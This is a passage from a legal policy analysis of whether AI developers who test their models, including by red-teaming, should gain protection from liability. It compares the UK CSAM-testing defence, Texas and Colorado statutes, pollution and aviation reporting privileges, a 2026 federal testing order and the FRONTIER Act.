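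An authorised charity could run tests designed by outsiders, who would never have to see the images. An academic would submit prompts and receive the failure rates. This would let more people question a developer's claims without giving more people access to illegal material, though the charity might need extra staff.

### Companies that choose not to test

The defence allows testing but does not require it. Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) reports that Baroness Kidron called the measure "permission, not obligation" in the debate on 2 March 2026. A company that has avoided looking for CSAM can still avoid it, but can no longer blame the criminal law if it never applies for authorisation. BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that some campaigners wanted the government to go further.

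The first version of Kidron's proposal, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, would have required online services, including generative AI models, to assess how likely they were to help someone create child abuse images. If they found a risk, they would have had to agree with Ofcom or the National Crime Agency on measures to reduce it. A company not already covered by the Online Safety Act could have faced a penalty of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. Her March version also set a 14-day deadline for reducing the risk.

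Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, supported the duty because the bill's ban on image generators did not deal with general-purpose models that users could jailbreak, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). Davies agreed with the duty's aim but asked what standard the assessments would have to meet, how the rules would apply to companies of very different sizes, and what would happen if an assessment was superficial.

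Hanson opposed the duty, arguing that it would duplicate the Online Safety Act and create legal uncertainty. He said the testing defence would help companies carry out the risk assessments that the Online Safety Act already requires. The government proposed to bring more chatbots under that law instead. Kidron replied that officials could not tell her whether this would cover generative models more widely. She insisted on a vote but expected to lose, and the Act's section on image generators does not contain her duty.

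Her criticism is persuasive, because fear of prosecution is only one reason not to test. Testing also costs money and can produce evidence for lawsuits, and the defence doesn't change that. Hanson's reply is strongest for companies that the Online Safety Act clearly covers and weakest for developers that only release a model for others to use.

A harm list makes Davies's questions easier to answer. A regulator could define the prohibited outputs, set a minimum number of attempts for each, and accept results from an authorised charity if a small company could not run the test itself. It could then reject an assessment that consisted of a few prompts and a general assurance of safety. Ministers may also be able to introduce such rules through a new power, described by the law firm Wiggin, to make regulations aimed at reducing the risks of illegal AI-generated content.

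Even a compulsory test before release would miss some abuse, because offenders can download a model with public weights, remove its safeguards and run it on their own computers. AISI and Thorn have therefore published a voluntary protocol that also covers model-hosting websites, which can monitor misuse and restrict access to dangerous versions.

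## Should good-faith testing shield a developer from liability?

A developer that finds a harm by testing and fixes it quickly has a good case for avoiding fines and punitive damages, but a much weaker one for refusing to compensate people it has injured or withholding its test records from them. Texas protects developers that discover violations through testing, while Colorado has voted to drop a stricter version of the same defence. Research on pollution law suggests that companies report more violations when they expect lenient treatment, but there is little evidence that keeping audit reports secret leads to more audits.

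### Three ways to reward testing

| Shield | What the developer must do | What it gains | What it costs an injured person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found-and-fixed defence | Discover the harm through testing and correct it | Lower penalties, or none | Nothing, unless the defence also blocks compensation |
| Evidence bar | Test, usually in confidence | Opponents cannot use the test records in court | Proof of what the developer knew |
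| Presumption of due care | Test against a recognised list of harms | The court assumes it was careful unless the other side proves otherwise | The burden of proving that the testing was inadequate |

Suppose a developer discovers on 1 March that its chatbot encourages self-harm, and fixes the problem on 20 March. The chatbot contributes to one user's injury on 10 February and another's on 10 March. If a found-and-fixed defence covers only fines and punitive damages, both users can still claim compensation. Under an evidence bar, the user injured in March cannot use the test report to show that the developer had known for nine days. Under a presumption of due care, both users must show that the testing was careless even though it followed the list.

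In American law, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence already generally prevents a plaintiff from using a safety improvement made after an injury to prove negligence or a defect. The rule covers the fix on 20 March. Many courts do not extend it to the investigation behind a fix, so it gives little protection to a developer worried that its test reports will be used against it.

### The Texas and Colorado defences

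Under the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, a defendant "may not be found liable" if it discovers a violation through "testing, including adversarial testing or red-team testing". Among other things, the Act forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm or crime, or with intent to discriminate unlawfully. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and appears not to have been amended since.

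The same protection applies if the defendant learns of the violation from feedback, including from any "other person who believes a violation has occurred". A Texas developer can therefore gain a defence from an uninvited researcher's email, even if it did not want to learn of the violation. An internal review counts only if the developer also substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework.

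The clause does not require the developer to fix anything. Read literally, it would protect a company whose managers ignored a violation that its red team had found. A court could avoid that result by treating continued operation as a new violation. A separate provision gives companies 60 days to cure a violation after the attorney general notifies them, and bars a lawsuit if they document the cure within that time.

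The Texas defence has limited value because the main prohibitions depend on intent. A company whose chatbot encourages suicide by accident has not broken this rule and needs no defence, while a company that built it for that purpose already knows what testing would show. The defence also works only against the attorney general, so an injured user can still sue for negligence under other law. The attorney general can still demand a description of "any known limitations" of the system.

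The penalties are also small compared with the damages a large developer may fear from a jury. In the earlier model, the extra liability from knowing about a flaw had to fall from $45 million to below $40 million before the developer would test. The maximum Texas penalty for a violation that cannot be cured is $200,000, so the defence would have to remove penalties for at least 26 such violations to change the developer's decision.

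The Colorado General Assembly set stricter conditions in *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), which dealt with discrimination by AI systems used for important decisions such as hiring and lending. Its defence required a company to show that it "discovers and cures a violation" through adversarial testing, an internal review, or feedback it had encouraged. The company also had to comply with a recognised risk framework, such as NIST's general framework together with the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. It had the burden of proving all this, and the defence applied only to cases brought by the attorney general.

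That law also let a business that used an AI system give the attorney general privileged documents without losing the privilege. But if the business discovered, through testing or otherwise, that the system had discriminated, it had to notify the attorney general within 90 days.

Colorado replaced the law before it was due to take effect. The state had already delayed its start to June 2026, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* also mentions a federal court injunction and a lawsuit from Elon Musk. The governor signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the old defence appears to remain in law until then, though there is no sign that anyone has used it. Davis Wright Tremaine's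 *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a pending challenge by Musk's company xAI could delay the new law.

The new law has no defence for adversarial testing. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to cure a violation if a cure seems possible, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. A test record may be the best proof that a company knew, so the law gives companies a small reason not to test. Developers must also tell their business customers about known risks, and a developer that has never tested has fewer to disclose.

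Shook, Hardy & Bacon argues in *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* that the loss of the defences matters less than it appears to. The new law also removed the duty to use reasonable care against discrimination and the requirement to run a risk-management programme, so companies have fewer duties they could be accused of breaching. They can still face claims under ordinary anti-discrimination law.

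### Protected records in other industries

Industries that inspect themselves have long made the same complaint as AI developers. A company that audits its factories for breaches of pollution rules creates a record that a regulator or an injured neighbour could use against it. In 1993 Oregon became the first US state to make such reports privileged. More than 20 states later adopted a privilege, immunity from penalties, or both. Oregon's privilege does not protect a company that finds a violation but does not promptly start correcting it.

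The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed audit privileges and chose instead to reduce fines for companies that find and fix their own violations. Under a policy it adopted in 1995 and revised in 2000, a company can avoid the entire punitive part of a fine if it finds a violation through systematic auditing, reports it within 21 days and generally corrects it within 60. Repeat violations and violations that caused serious harm do not qualify. The agency can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rules.

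By October 1999 about 670 organisations had used the policy to disclose possible violations at more than 2,700 facilities. That is substantial use, but it does not reveal how many of them would have audited or reported anyway. Four studies help to answer that question:

- A 1995 survey of American businesses by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse found that the few larger companies that did not audit mostly saw no need to. Concern about confidentiality was among their least important reasons.
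- A 1998 study by the National Conference of State Legislatures found no clear difference in auditing between states with and without audit laws.
- Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, in *Coerced Confessions* (2008), found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations to the EPA if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Recent enforcement action against a facility also made disclosure more likely.
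- Alexander Pfaff and Chris William Sanchirico, in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), found that the violations companies disclosed were usually minor. They more often concerned reporting than emissions, compared with the violations that ordinary enforcement uncovered.

These findings support lenient penalties over secrecy and suggest that leniency works best when a company also expects inspections. None of the studies was an experiment. States that pass immunity laws differ from other states in many ways, and the two surveys relied on what companies said about themselves.

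Aviation is a more encouraging example. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system that lets pilots and others report safety problems. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates them, generally cannot use the reports in enforcement. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless it involved a crime or an accident. Reports rose from about 400 a month in the early years to about 8,000 by the late 2010s. Air traffic also grew and filing a report became easier, so the protection does not account for the whole increase.

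In 2001 Denmark passed a law that protected people in aviation who reported their mistakes. Reports to the country's air traffic control service rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. But the law also made reporting compulsory, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the protection.

American hospitals have the broadest protection for records. Under a 2005 federal law, a hospital can send its analysis of medical errors to a patient safety organisation, and courts generally cannot order disclosure of that analysis, though the patient's medical record stays available. In 2019 the inspector general of the health department reported that 59% of general hospitals worked with such an organisation. Of those, 80% said its feedback had helped prevent later harm. The 80% figure is the hospitals' own opinion, and it does not show how many errors they would have analysed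 without the law.

In 2014 Kentucky's highest court held that a hospital could not use the federal privilege to withhold an incident report that state law required it to create. A privilege for voluntary AI testing would face the same problem, covering less and less as more laws require developers to test their models and keep the results.

### How a list could settle what counts as enough

A presumption of due care is the only one of the three shields that would address developers' uncertainty about how much testing will satisfy a court. If an official list defined each harm and the amount of testing it needed, a developer could complete the tests and know whether it qualified for the presumption.

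Some laws already use standards this way. Since 2018, Ohio has had a defence against certain data breach claims for companies whose security programmes follow a recognised framework. Connecticut's 2021 law protects such companies only from punitive damages, so their customers can still recover their losses. The Texas AI law presumes that a defendant used reasonable care. Goodwin expects businesses under Colorado's new law to use governance frameworks and standards to show that they were careful, even without a formal presumption.

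Existing US lists are too vague to serve as the basis for a liability shield. NIST's profile doesn't specify how many prompts to try for each risk, so a developer that tried three could say it had tested against the profile. Texas law also refers to the profile's "most recent version", so if the White House had the category on harmful bias removed, a company could comply without testing for bias.

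A usable rule would have to specify the number of attempts, the version of the model and the required result. Suppose it requires 3,000 attempts with no failures. A pass would be fairly good evidence that the model fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. But if the model has 10 million conversations on the subject in a year, a failure rate just below one in 1,000 would produce almost 10,000 harmful answers. A court should therefore be able to treat a pass as evidence that the developer took care, without treating the product as safe.

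### The 2026 federal testing framework

The federal government now offers to test the most capable models before release, but it does not appear to protect developers who take part from lawsuits. President Trump ordered the programme on 2 June 2026. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, agencies must develop a classified process for measuring how well models can hack, and decide when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners.

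Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a compulsory licence. PBS's *Trump signs executive order* reports that Trump cancelled a signing event in May because he disliked an earlier version of the text and did not want to slow American companies down. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government finished the framework by its August deadline and was discussing next steps.

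Developers may gain an expert assessment from the National Security Agency, which runs the benchmarks, and a say in who gets early access. The order also emphasises protecting intellectual property, according to Steptoe's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Review*. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reports that unanswered questions about this exchange have raised doubts that the programme will work.

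Companies may still feel they have little choice but to take part. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the framework as voluntary in form but with "mandatory implications". A developer that declined a free government test and then released a model that attacked a hospital would have trouble persuading a jury that it had been careful.

Taking part could also increase a developer's liability. If the government designates a model as a covered frontier model, the developer can no longer say it was unaware of the model's hacking ability. Secrecy may limit this risk, because a plaintiff would struggle to get a classified result into court, but it might also prevent the developer from showing the jury a reassuring result. The framework measures only hacking, so it doesn't help a developer worried about claims over self-harm or discrimination.

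### Whom the FRONTIER Act protects

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would require the largest developers to undergo outside assessment. It would protect the assessors from most lawsuits but give developers no equivalent protection.

The assessment rule covers developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire a federally licensed independent verification organisation. At least every six months, the organisation would assess whether the developer was adequately controlling catastrophic risks. The bill defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack.

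If such a catastrophe happened, the verifier would be immune from every claim except those for death or serious physical injury caused by "willful misconduct", which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not sue the verifier, even if the verifier had lied on purpose. The immunity covers only catastrophic risks, so victims of smaller harms could still sue.

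One practical reason to protect verifiers from liability is that a claim could far exceed their fees. If a verifier earned $10 million a year from a developer, a $1 billion claim would equal 100 years of fees, and few insurers would cover it. But immunity also weakens the verifier's financial reason to be careful. The bill relies instead on the threat of losing the licence. The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

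The immunity would not cover most outside testers. A separate section of the bill would require a wider group of developers to hire a third party to audit each year whether they follow their own safety rules. Those auditors would get no immunity, and neither would bounty hunters or uninvited researchers. A verifier's subcontractors would take on all of its obligations, but the bill does not clearly give them the same immunity.

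Under the bill, developers would face penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. A developer would have a limited excuse for an inaccurate statement in its public report on a model if it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. No clause makes a favourable assessment a defence to a lawsuit. The bill would block many state rules on catastrophic AI risks but preserve generally applicable laws, probably including negligence law.

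The assessments would also produce evidence for both sides of a lawsuit. Each must identify any "failure, deficiency, or material weakness" in the developer's safeguards, and the developer must publish a redacted copy. The bill exempts the government's copies from public-records requests, but an injured person who sued could still demand the developer's copy. A favourable assessment would help the developer show that it was careful, but ignoring an unfavourable one could be very expensive. Because the assessment is compulsory, the developer could not avoid this risk by refusing to be assessed.

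The bill is far from becoming law. The House referred it to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. IAPP's *A view from DC* suggests that an earlier draft also protected only the verifiers, so the choice does not look like an oversight.

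### What injured people could lose

If a rule had kept Meta's internal research out of evidence, the Los Angeles jury might never have learned what the company knew about the harm to young users. Such a rule could harm victims even more in an AI case. A plane crash leaves wreckage and a patient has a medical record, but the only trace of a harmful answer may be in a log that the developer controls.

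Supporters of an evidence bar can reply that it should protect the record but not the underlying facts. Aviation law makes a similar distinction. Nobody can use the National Transportation Safety Board's report on the probable cause of a crash in a lawsuit for damages, but the facts its investigators collected are available. In an AI case, a plaintiff could still establish the facts, for example by entering the same prompts, just as they could when a developer claims attorney-client privilege.

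If test results are barred as evidence, a plaintiff can prove the underlying facts independently only if the tested model still exists. Developers replace their models often, and a lawsuit may begin two years after the injury. Any evidence bar should therefore require the developer to keep the tested version, its settings and the relevant users' logs, and to give the plaintiff's experts access to them.

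Barring test records from evidence without requiring developers to fix the flaws they find could also make products more dangerous. Suppose a developer discovers a flaw. Fixing it would cost $60 million in lost revenue and leave $5 million of liability, for a total of $65 million. Leaving it alone would mean $50 million of liability, plus another $45 million if a jury learned that the developer knew. If the jury could see the test record, inaction would cost $95 million, so the developer would fix the flaw. Barring the record would cut that to $50 million, and a developer that cared only about money would do nothing.

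The protection should therefore lapse if the developer does not act on what the testing finds. Such a rule would not have helped Meta if the plaintiffs were right that the company left the harmful features in place.

If the law protected test results only while they stayed confidential, developers would have a new reason to forbid outside testers from publishing them. Legislators could avoid this by making a result inadmissible in certain cases without making it secret. A researcher could then publish a flaw, and other developers could check their own models for it.

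A simpler solution is to protect developers from punishment but not from paying compensation. Knowing about a flaw mainly exposes a developer to fines and punitive damages. Waiving these penalties for developers that fix flaws promptly would make them less afraid of testing, and injured people would still recover the full cost of their injuries. Some fear would remain because a test record can also help a plaintiff prove negligence, but that is a reasonable tradeoff for keeping the evidence available.

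### Minimum effort, deadlines and reckless release

A presumption based on a list may encourage developers to test only for the listed harms. Even the main lists have gaps. AILuminate v1.0, for example, does not cover bias. The presumption should apply only to the harm the developer tested for, so a good result on defamation would not help in a discrimination case. It should also fail if the developer had warning of a problem that the list did not cover.

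Another answer is to rely on expert judgement instead of a fixed list. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King praises the bill for licensing verifiers to assess each developer's safeguards instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Verifiers can respond to new risks faster than legislators can. But a developer could not know in advance what its verifier would accept, and developers like a list because it removes that uncertainty. As a compromise, an agency could set a short list of compulsory tests and update it every year, and verifiers could demand more.

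Companies could also gain legal protection just by producing paperwork. Pfaff and Sanchirico's findings on pollution suggest that an AI developer could build an impressive record by finding and fixing trivial flaws. Colorado's 2024 law partly guarded against this by making the company prove its defence. A regulator could go further by repeating a random sample of the tests and withdrawing protection if the results were much worse than the developer had reported.

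A company that learns of a lawsuit could quickly run a red-team exercise and claim credit for discovering the flaw that prompted the suit. The EPA's policy excludes violations that a company discloses only after a regulator or a private plaintiff was already likely to find them, but the Texas law has no such exclusion.

The 60-day period in the Texas law, Colorado's new law and the EPA's policy is long for an AI product. A chatbot that gives 1,000 harmful answers a day would give 60,000 before the deadline. Retraining a model may take weeks, but a developer can often switch off a feature or add a filter within hours. A better rule would require the developer to limit the harm within a few days and allow longer for a permanent fix.

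A deadline alone would still protect some reckless companies. Suppose a developer's tests show that its chatbot often gives suicide methods to distressed users, and the developer launches it the next morning with a plan to fix the problem within 60 days. The developer has tested in good faith and may meet the deadline, but it has knowingly exposed the public to a serious danger. A shield should therefore exclude serious flaws that the developer knew about at launch. The Texas law starts sensibly by barring the attorney general from seeking penalties over a system that nobody has deployed. Developers can test such a system freely and fix what they find before release.

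To prove that a developer released a system recklessly, an injured person would need the records that an evidence bar protects. A judge could read the records in private and disclose them if they gave reasonable grounds to believe that the developer had known of a serious danger. Courts already examine documents this way in disputes over attorney-client privilege. This review would add cost and delay, and developers could not be certain that their records would stay out of court.
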